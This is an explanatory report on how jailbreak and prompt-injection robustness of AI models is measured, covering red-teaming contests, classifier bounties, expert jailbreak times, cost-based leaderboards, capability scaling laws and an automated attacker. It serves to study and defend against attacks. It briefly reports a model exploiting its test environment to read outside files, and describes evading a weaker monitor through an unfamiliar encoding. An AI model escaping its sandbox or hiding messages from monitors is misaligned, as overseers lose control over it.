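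Comparisons of one developer's models on the same test are more informative. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the Arena attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. None of the attacks had been written against Gemini 3 Pro, which must have helped it. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, quotes Anthropic's own tests of agents that use a web browser, in which the attack success rate per scenario fell more steeply, from 49.36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6, with many tries allowed at each scenario.

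Only some developers have made their models much harder to attack. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares eleven open-weight models, including Reflection's own Beam, on two fixed prompt-injection tests. Planted instructions succeeded 0.0% of the time on both tests against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and more than 43% of the time on both against Inkling 1T. Against Beam, they succeeded 3.1% of the time on one test and 3.6% on the other.

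The tracker also has results for jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, tested on models released in November 2026. A single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons against GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% and 3.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan takes the attacks for its tests from its contests, so people writing new attacks for these models might succeed more often.

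### Two trials with almost no successes

Some recent trials have produced no successful attacks. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a few lines of instructions telling it never to reveal credentials in response to anything in an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none of them got the secret. The attempts cost Irarrázaval $500 in model use and got his Google account suspended for receiving too much mail.

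For the other trial, Saban wrote attacks by hand from descriptions in earlier papers and planted them in simulated websites where agents were carrying out multi-step tasks. None of the 140 attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Saban excluded a banking task from that count because its correct answer had changed during the experiment. With that task included, 2 of 158 attacks succeeded.

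When all *n* attempts fail, the true success rate may still be above zero, but its 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*. This bound is the success rate *p* at which *n* attempts would all fail only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*), which equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3.

The upper bound on the attack success rate is 3/6,000, or 0.05%, for the email assistant and 3/140, or 2.1%, for the browser agents. Saban gives 2.6% for the browser agents, using a two-sided interval with 2.5% in each tail. If the two excluded successes count, the bound for 158 attempts is about 4%.

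The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. One person's attempts are not independent, because someone with a poor idea may send three versions of it. If each person's emails had to either all succeed or all fail, the email challenge would have had only 2,000 independent trials, and the bound would be 0.15% of people rather than 0.05% of attempts.

Differences in skill matter more. Suppose that one person in a thousand can break the assistant on 5% of tries and nobody else can. Among 2,000 people there would be about two such experts. If each made three attempts, there would be a 74% chance (0.95^6) that all six failed, so the challenge would probably end without a leak. Yet either expert would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. The bound of 0.05% would be correct for the average attempt by this crowd but useless for predicting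 what a determined expert could do.

Participants in the challenge averaged three attempts each, compared with 585 in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The challenge also tested only one scenario. Arena participants failed to break Opus 4.5, an earlier model in the same family, in 24 of 37 scenarios, so it is not surprising that every attack on its successor failed in a single scenario. Willison thinks developers' training has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against relying on that training where an attack could do irreversible damage.

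Saban's 140 attempts are even less like independent draws, because they came from a limited set of templates and nobody revised them after a failure. Saban also ran a simple automated search. All 100 of its attempts failed, but it had only five tries at each combination of task and starting text.

The same two models did far worse when Saban put hand-written attacks into instruction files for coding agents. One method succeeded in all 40 attempts against Sonnet 4.6, and one succeeded in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. Averaged over all the methods, the success rates were 33.3% against Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% against GPT-5.4. According to Saban, the models did worse because developers have trained them heavily against attacks on web pages, which earlier researchers had studied most. A bound of 2.1% for browsing therefore cannot be applied to coding, even for the same model.

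### What prize money changes

Contest prizes buy a lot of effort for little money. The Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, held in spring 2025, awarded $171,800, or about $2.76 per successful attack, and the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena paid about $4.63 per success. The organisers paid so little because most participants won nothing. Only 161 people won money in the Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, and the largest total was $9,262. If each attempt took a minute, its participants worked 30,000 hours for less than $6 an hour.

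Participants evidently come for jobs and enjoyment as well as money. The top ten in that contest also won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, and Gray Swan had hired more than ten of its participants as contractors by June 2025, according to its *Introducing the Gray Swan AI Proving Ground* (2025). *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers* describes a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company who began by jailbreaking models for fun.

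The type of prize affects who takes part, which can change the success rate even if the models stay the same. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company reopened the Arena in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. It was Gray Swan's largest prize pool so far, and the company's *Latest News* presents the contest as a search for new red-teamers from all backgrounds. Beginners should lower the average success rate. In Hazard Hunt a month later, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) had any success.

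Larger prizes probably make people keep trying for longer, though the contests do not isolate the effect. Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, offered $40,000 and drew 631 participants, who made 100,000 attempts by Gray Swan's count, or about 160 each. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena offered the same amount a year later, and participants averaged 585 attempts. By then the site had regular competitors who had practised on earlier contests, which may have mattered more than the money.

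Prizes also give competitors a reason to use any tools they can. The Arena's 2025 rules required participants to write attacks by hand, without scripts or bots, but one competitor told Gray Swan in an interview that Claude had written a 4,225-word text for an attack. The contests' hit rates therefore include attacks by some competitors who had help from models, and nobody has published how many did.

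Finally, the scoring affects which models people attack. The main leaderboard in spring 2025 counted distinct successes, so a second success against the same model in the same scenario added nothing to a person's score. People who had beaten the easy models had to move on to the hard ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning drew 118,905 attempts, twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, even though attempts on Llama succeeded more than three times as often. This had little effect on the overall success rate, which would rise only from 3.5% to 3.6% if every model had equal weight. A contest that paid a fixed sum for every success would encourage people to stay with the weakest model. Bug bounties, which pay large sums for rare finds, push people further towards the hardest targets.

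## Expert hours, bounties and the price of a universal jailbreak

An attack that works once can score in a contest, but someone seeking help with a biological weapon would need good answers to many questions. Evaluators testing safeguards against that kind of misuse therefore look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many questions. They usually report how many hours or dollars it took to find the first one, rather than a success rate.

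*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why universal jailbreaks matter most. People without scientific training can't check a model's answers, and they need detailed help with most steps of a long process. If the steps are independent and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. With a jailbreak that works 95% of the time, the chance is about 60%.

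A hit rate is also a poor summary of this kind of search. Suppose an expert's first 1,999 prompts fail and the 2,000th is a jailbreak that works with almost any request, giving a hit rate of 0.05%. If the expert then uses the jailbreak for another 2,000 requests, the rate rises to about 50%, although the system is no weaker than before. The time to the first universal jailbreak avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the expert does afterwards.

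### Ten minutes against seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long expert red-teamers took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended topics, in two leading AI systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The first system took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness worked. The second took more than 7 hours, because the expert had to develop a new attack. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

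Each figure describes a single search, so luck could explain part of the 40-fold difference. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, search times follow an exponential distribution, in which very short and very long searches are both fairly common. A single 7-hour search then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 280 hours for the true average. If the two systems were equally hard to break, one search would still take at least 42 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. The second system was therefore very probably harder to break, but the true ratio could be far from 40.

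The UK AI Security Institute found that some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. It attributes the difference mainly to how much work developers put into safeguards, rather than to how capable their models are generally. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's work, Davies (2025) gives jailbreak times for a single model of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also says open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users can switch off the filters and cheaply remove the refusal training, and the developer can't repair copies that people already have.

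The Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so counting broken systems would have shown no progress. Finding a jailbreak did take more expert hours than before, but only for some developers and topics.

The testers who worked these hours were also unusually well informed. When the Institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the models without some of their protections, and internal policy guidance. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off some safeguards so they could examine others separately. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. But a determined outsider might keep going for weeks, and other experts might be faster than the few whose times the Institute has published.

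The time taken to find the first jailbreak doesn't show how many others remain, or how long the next one would take to find after a fix. Testing in several rounds, with fixes in between, gives some idea of this.

### Expert testing of the 2026 models

OpenAI's models went through such rounds in 2026, with cyberattacks as the main concern. The Decoder reports that the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks where the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking whether the final version worked.

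OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes several rounds of testing on the next model. The Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. These jailbreaks did not seem to make the model less capable on public tests of offensive hacking. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but the Institute still expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

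As in the biology tests, the experts had help that an attacker would lack. They knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and could see the monitor's reasoning and how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Four private red-teaming organisations had similar access for more than a month from 3 June, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. Many of these testers have worked on several OpenAI releases and improved their methods along the way, so if a new model takes them as long to break as the last one did, it is probably harder to break.

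OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. The best one it found initially let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark, which fell to 0% after repairs. The Institute's experts kept finding other jailbreaks, so blocking that one did not make the model secure.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI calls it significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, based on its own tests and on internal and external red-teaming. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so the share Astra did not refuse was about a fifth of Sol's. These rates come from the developer's own tests and can't be converted into hours of expert work.

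Anthropic said that outsiders as well as its own staff had red-teamed Claude Fable 5 extensively before its release in June 2026. Soon after the launch, according to SecurityWeek, the company disputed a claim that someone had jailbroken the model. Such disputes are hard to settle without an agreed standard for what counts as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed one for cyber misuse, which adds up scores for four things:

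- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how easily someone who knows it can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

Expert hours mostly measure how hard a jailbreak is to find. A jailbreak that takes months to find scores zero for ease of discovery, but could still do a great deal of damage once someone has it. Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

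Outside testers look for other problems too. Anthropic's later system card covering Mythos 5.1 reports that an external partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated this as low severity.

### The first bounty on Constitutional Classifiers

A bounty involves many more people than an expert team does, and pays them mainly for results. Anthropic has used bounties to test its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that monitor an assistant's conversations and block harmful content. It trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow.

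Sharma and colleagues describe the first bounty, run through the security company HackerOne. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, professional red-teamers and motivated newcomers, and estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants attacked a prototype defense for the long-superseded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had to find one jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Rewards rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report.

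Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate on participants' self-reported hours, so it may be too high. None of the 113 reports participants submitted contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. When answers needed about as much detail as that model gives, no report contained more than five. Even the most successful participant reached only six, by combining several reports.

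Whether these results include a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain. Nine reports included answers to more than six of the ten questions at half detail, so they seem to qualify at that level, though not at the stricter standard. However, Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the safeguards.

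The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. A system that refuses so many requests will also block many attacks. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and required 23.7% more computation. It blocked more than 95% of a set of artificial jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the bounty's participants spent their thousands of hours testing the prototype and never attacked this version with the low refusal rate.

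### What the rewards bought

Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. Almost $3,000 of that went on surveys about how long people had worked. The Arena's contests paid a few dollars per successful attack, whereas Anthropic's spending produced no complete success.

The bounty did provide some useful information. One apparent universal jailbreak had benefited from a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens (pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. The bounty also exposed the weaknesses in the grading. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so the same participants might have done much better or worse with a different ten questions.

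The group found no full jailbreak in 4,720 hours. By the same reasoning as for the email challenge, this suggests, with 95% confidence, that a similar group would find one at most about once every 1,570 hours. That rate is an average across a mixed group. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute broke every system for which the institute has published times, spending only hours on each.

Later bounties offered more money. Cunningham and colleagues report on bounties for four versions of the classifiers, with top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000 and eight questions instead of ten. They call a jailbreak high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions at half detail. The table gives the results and the share of real users' requests that each version refused.

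| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The production version, built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved the usability problem. It refused about one request in 2,000 and cost far less to run than the earlier design. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found no universal jailbreak.

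The evidence that it was also harder to break is weaker than the table suggests, because participants made far fewer attempts against it. At the earlier design's rates, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.1 universal jailbreaks, with a 32% chance of producing none. The chance of at most one high-risk jailbreak would be 12%. For the last two versions, Anthropic also replaced half the questions, showed participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and moved more of the reward towards jailbreaks that answered many questions. These changes probably improved the testing, but they make the versions harder to compare.

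The time to find a jailbreak also depends on whose hours are counted. The only high-risk jailbreak against the production version took the person who found it 30 hours, but dividing everyone's hours by the number of successes gives 1,736. The first figure is closer to what one skilled attacker might need, and the second to the total time a recruited crowd would spend before someone succeeds. The finders of the four universal jailbreaks against the earlier design reported taking 27 hours on average, and the one against the second version took 100.

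A bounty can also fail to attract people who could have succeeded. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools, after participants had made 569,000 attempts without finding one. Pay may be part of the reason. If one person had won the full $35,000 for breaking the production version, the prize would have averaged about $20 per hour of participants' combined time, and most participants would have received none of it. An expert who can earn a steady fee elsewhere has little reason to take that risk. Automation has also changed the chances of success, since the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

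### A price in dollars

The hours that different teams report are hard to compare, because the people, the access and the questions all differ. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to avoid this problem by running the same attacks on every model. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They then tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer had chosen.

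The test covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each combination was first tried on eight harmful requests per domain. Combinations that succeeded on at least half were tried on 24 more, and those that passed that round were tried on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain. The table shows the results for the four newest models, from July 2026.

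| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |

The raw counts understate the expert's contribution, because the expert chose half as many combinations as were chosen at random. Each of the expert's combinations was 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's combinations mostly succeeded in the same domains as the random ones, but more often (the rank correlation between domains was 0.93 across the two models). Against the two strongest models, the expert's experience made no difference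 to the number of universal jailbreaks.

Newer models were not always harder to break. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had none for biology, so even the developers with weaker safeguards seem to have protected that topic best, much as the UK AI Security Institute had found.

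The counts probably miss some jailbreaks. People checked 600 responses and found that the automated judges had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. These errors are unlikely to explain the zeros, because people found no successes in 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two earlier models from the same developers.

### What the price depends on

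The $58 is the total cost of running the random search on Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. It includes the model's usage fees but not the labour of building the toolkit. The figure therefore depends partly on what the developer charges, so a model with lower fees would look easier to break than an equally robust model with higher fees.

An average also suits an attacker who wants dozens of jailbreaks better than one who needs a single one. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first success. In simplified form, it multiplies three quantities:

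cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before a success × attempts per combination

The estimate also accounts for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are less useful to an attacker than ten different ideas. It assumes the attacker tests each combination on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on 103. By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206, depending on the domain and excluding biology. If the attacker skips the eight-request test, it costs $719 to $954. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the corresponding ranges are $307 to $581 and about $1,900 to $6,200.

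Grok 4.5 is cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini 3.1 Pro under every method, but the ranking of domains by cost can change. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes cyber misuse as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at a cost of $24. In the second estimate, cyber misuse is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 failed. The announcement also reports that $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain. That goes beyond the main results, which include no universal jailbreak for biology on this model.

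The $14,000 figure for the strongest models is an estimated minimum. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations would. Timm and colleagues calculated what a search would cost if the share were right at such a limit. The result depends mostly on how many combinations they tried, and ten times as many failures would have made it roughly ten times as high. Biology on the two weaker models has the same minimum of about $14,200, so the figure can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is harder to break than Grok 4.5 on biology.

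The $14,000 minimum also applies only to someone who searches in this way. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to the target's responses, because these cost too much to run at this scale. The red-teamer chose all 500 combinations from experience and did not tailor them to any one model. Human experts normally adapt their attacks, which can make a large difference. FAR.AI's leaderboard test found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, but the UK AI Security Institute's experts had found them in every round before the launch on 9 July, often within hours. An expert who charged $200 an hour and needed ten hours would cost $2,000, a seventh of the leaderboard's minimum. OpenAI had worked to block those jailbreaks by the time FAR.AI ran its test, and the Institute's experts had seen feedback from the safeguards that FAR.AI's software did not have. Even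 so, $14,000 is best read as the price of a random search with this toolkit, and a skilled person might need to spend much less.

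## Predicting attack success from the capability gap

In FAR.AI's test, an experienced red-teamer's choices led to no more universal jailbreaks than random choices did against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One possible explanation is that an attacker's skill makes little difference once the target is much more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, using language models in place of human red-teamers. They studied more than 600 pairings of an attacker model with a target model and fitted a curve that predicts how often an attacker will succeed. From this curve, they concluded that people may become ineffective against future models.

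Models are convenient stand-ins for human attackers because researchers can choose them from a wide range of ability and test each one against dozens of targets. People get bored and have to be paid, and hardly anyone could afford 600 such pairings with them.

### The curve

The attackers imitated human red-teamers, trying to get harmful help from the target. The attack success rates count each attacker's best result from up to 25 tries.

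Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subject areas, with up to ten options per question. Simply subtracting one score from another would be misleading, because a point means more near the top of the scale. A model that goes from 50% to 55% gets rid of a tenth of its errors, while one that goes from 90% to 95% gets rid of half. They therefore converted each score *s* to log-odds:

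logit(*s*) = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

The capability gap is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's, so it is positive when the attacker is more capable:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The predicted success rate is an S-shaped function of the gap:

success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*k* × gap + *b*)))

In the fitted curve, *k* = 1.73 sets the steepness, and *b* = −0.79 sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable.

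When attacker and target have the same score, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^0.79), or 31%. If the 25 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 1.5% chance. If the attacker scores 60% and the target 80%, their log-odds are 0.41 and 1.39, the gap is −0.98, and the predicted rate falls to about 8%. If the scores are swapped, it rises to 71%.

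Attack success declines steadily as the target gets stronger relative to the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues describe a sharp drop once the target is ahead, but the curve has no sudden drop at that point. When the two have equal exam scores, the attack already fails more than half the time. To succeed half the time against a target that scores 80%, the attacker needs a score of about 86%. Each time the target's odds of answering an exam question correctly double, the odds of a successful attack fall by about 70%.

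### What made a model a good attacker

More capable models were better attackers. A target that scores 80% keeps that score unless its developer updates it, while the attackers available to the public keep improving. On the curve, replacing an attacker that scores 60% with one that scores 90% raises the success rate against that target from 8% to 65%. Panfilov and colleagues warn that better open models therefore increase the risk to existing systems.

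A model's scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, best predicted its success as an attacker. Panfilov and colleagues take this as a sign that attacking a chat model partly depends on persuasion, and they want developers to measure and limit how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

That is a reasonable precaution, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. Models that do well in psychology usually do well in other subjects too, so it is hard to tell which subject matters, and one of them would have had the highest correlation regardless. Multiple-choice psychology questions also test knowledge rather than the ability to persuade. It would be more convincing to compare two versions of one model that differ in persuasiveness but have the same exam scores.

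### From model attackers to people

The forecast about people assumes that they follow the same curve as the models that imitated them, that human capability stays constant, and that models keep improving. If all three hold, the gap between a person and the newest model becomes more and more negative, and the person's success rate falls towards zero.

Panfilov and colleagues place a human on the scale by assuming an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, without giving a source. The same number is a well-known estimate of expert accuracy on the original MMLU, an older and easier exam with four options per question. That exam's makers based the estimate partly on top test-takers' scores and partly on educated guesses. If the number comes from there, it is for a different test and describes a panel of specialists, each answering questions in their own field, rather than any one person. By comparison, crowdworkers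 scored 34.5% on the original MMLU.

The choice matters a great deal. The table applies the curve to a person who scores 89.8% and, for comparison, to a hypothetical person who scores 70%.

| Target's score | Predicted success, person at 89.8% | Predicted success, person at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 15% |
| 89.8% | 31% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 0.07% |

Against a target that scores 80%, lowering the person's score from 89.8% to 70% reduces the predicted success rate about as much as raising the target's score to 94%. The bottom row is also unreliable because predictions for the most capable targets depend heavily on the accuracy of the exam's answer key. If 3% of the key's answers were wrong, a model that knew everything would score 97%, and the odds at 99% are three times the odds at 97%.

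An exam score also probably doesn't measure how good a person is at attacking models. A law professor might do well on MMLU-Pro without knowing how to jailbreak a chatbot, and some of the best contest competitors might do poorly on it. A single score can also hide differences between people and models. In Pfründer and colleagues' lie-detection test, people and Llama 3.3 had similar overall success rates but succeeded on different stories.

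The limit of 25 tries is another problem. At 20 tries an hour, a person would use them up in 75 minutes, whereas the people who found universal jailbreaks in one of Anthropic's bounties took 27 hours on average. For the person at 89.8% and the target at 95%, the curve gives a success rate of 11% within 25 attempts. The average participant in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena made 585 attempts in all. If every request were equally breakable, that many attempts at one request would raise the success rate to 93%. The real figure would be lower because some requests hardly ever break, but the forecast that people will become ineffective applies at best to people who give up quickly.

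People can also do things that a model working through a set attack method cannot. They can invent a new attack when the known ones stop working, as the UK AI Security Institute's expert did in the seven-hour search. Once someone publishes such an attack, people who couldn't have invented it can use it, so the abilities of human attackers as a group are not really fixed. People can also work with an assistant as capable as the target, and they are then no longer limited to the capability of an unaided human. In Park and colleagues' study of shopping assistants, AI help more than tripled people's success rate. The forecast is more plausible for people working alone, who are only some of the human attackers to worry about.

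### Evidence from attacks that people wrote

Even if people behaved exactly like the models, the formula might not predict how an attacker's success changes as the target improves. Panfilov and colleagues present it as a way to predict success against a fixed target, and they also fitted separate curves to individual targets. For a single target, the gap changes only when the attacker does, so those curves are evidence that better attackers succeed more often. The forecast instead keeps the attacker the same and improves the target. Because the formula subtracts one log-odds from the other, it gives the two changes equal and opposite effects, but the real effects may not be equal.

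Attack success fell as capability rose across the study's target models. But more capable models also tend to be newer, and their developers have usually put more work into safety training, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from capability itself.

The UK AI Security Institute took attacks that people had written in the public contest of spring 2025, calculated their average success rate against each model, and compared it with the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The relationship was very weak. Its R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA score accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The Institute found no strong evidence that more capable systems resist attacks better without extra safeguards, though it had thought they might.

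An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, but this estimate is imprecise because it is based on so few models. If the Institute's comparison covered about 19 models, as the organisers' own replay did, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from roughly −0.17 to 0.67, taking the measured direction as positive. The result is therefore compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one in which capability accounts for 45% of the variation. It does rule out the possibility that capability alone almost entirely determines how robust a model is.

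### How both results could hold

Suppose two targets both score 80%, but one developer has spent heavily on safeguards and the other has not. In the formula, the two targets would have different values of *b*, say −3 for the well-defended target and 1 for the other. An attacker that scores 70% would then succeed 2% of the time against the first and 52% against the second. For an attacker that scores 90%, the rates would be 17% and 92%. Better attackers do better against both targets, which matches what Panfilov and colleagues found, but the targets' capability doesn't show which one is easier to break. If a sample included many developers who differed in this way, attack success would rise steeply with attacker capability but show no clear relationship to target capability.

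A narrower range of model capability also lowers R², even if the underlying relationship is the same. Panfilov and colleagues deliberately included models of very different sizes and abilities, while the contest concentrated on models that were fairly strong for early 2025. If capability accounted for 60% of the variation over a wide range of models, it would account for only about 14% among models whose capability varied a third as much.

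The attacks also differed. The model attackers could adapt to each target, but the Institute's figure comes from a fixed collection of attacks that had already worked on at least one target. A weak model may fail to follow a complicated attack and so look more robust than it is. Many of the contest's attacks were also indirect, and their success may have little to do with out-arguing a smarter opponent.

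Greater capability can make a system easier to attack. The Institute gives the example of a model protected by a weaker monitoring model. If the main model understands a language or encoding that the monitor does not, an attacker can use it to talk to the main model without the monitor understanding. Improving the main model alone makes this worse by adding ways to communicate that the monitor can't follow.

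The best evidence on the effect of capability comes from comparisons that hold either safeguards or capability steady. In Anthropic's 2022 tests, models with no safety measures were about as easy for crowdworkers to attack at 52 billion parameters as at 2.7 billion. Guo and colleagues retrained GPT-5-Mini, which cut people's success per assignment from 36.2% to 11.7% while capability stayed about the same. The curve predicts a fall of that size from capability alone if the target's exam score rises from, for example, 83% to 92%.

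Given these results, capability alone is fairly unlikely to make a model much more robust against jailbreaks. It probably helps indirectly, since a more capable model may learn more from the same safety training, as Anthropic's 2022 tests weakly suggested. If so, a capable model whose developer neglects safeguards would get little of this benefit.

Results on newer models support the same conclusion, although nobody designed them to test the curve. Between the spring 2025 contest and Hazard Hunt in November 2026, the success rate per attempt fell against the hardest target but rose against the easiest. The easiest target in 2026, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, was very probably more capable than the easiest in 2025, Llama 3.3 70B. If greater capability were enough to make a model harder for humans to break, the success rate against the easiest target should have fallen too.

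## GPT-Red compared with human red-teamers

After Panfilov and colleagues used models to imitate human red-teamers, OpenAI trained a model called GPT‑Red to outperform people. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, *GPT‑Red*, reports that the attacker broke a target model in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Nine months earlier, a study by researchers from several AI companies and universities had found that people beat the best automated attacker. Automated attackers improved between the two studies, but the studies also counted human success in very different ways.

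### Two sides trained against each other

Eric Wallace, who led the twenty-round experiment of 2021, is also the first author of the technical paper on GPT-Red. The new method resembles the old one, but a model replaces the crowdworkers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how an attacking model and several defending models learn at the same time, by trial and error.

In each round, the software picks a target model, a harmful goal, and a task for an AI agent, such as searching the web or fixing code. GPT-Red may change only one part of what the target reads, such as a single search result or a few unimportant files. It can test drafts on the target and revise them, but only its final version counts.

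GPT-Red earns a reward only if the final attack obeys the rules of the scenario and makes the target carry out the harmful goal. The target earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task. If resisting were enough, a target could earn the full reward by abandoning every task. As the targets learn to resist one kind of attack, that kind stops earning rewards, and GPT-Red has to find another.

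In early runs with a single target, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks. Training against many targets with different weaknesses taught it to probe each one. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed models, the attacks it found for one often failed on the others.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for the same stage of training its recent GPT-5 products, and has kept it for internal use. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil, an automated system at Anthropic that uses Claude to search for jailbreaks in the company's models and to design better safeguards.

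### What the 13% counts

To compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers, OpenAI used a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the late-2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The announcement describes the results as shares of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues describe them as average attack success rates, which can be quite different.

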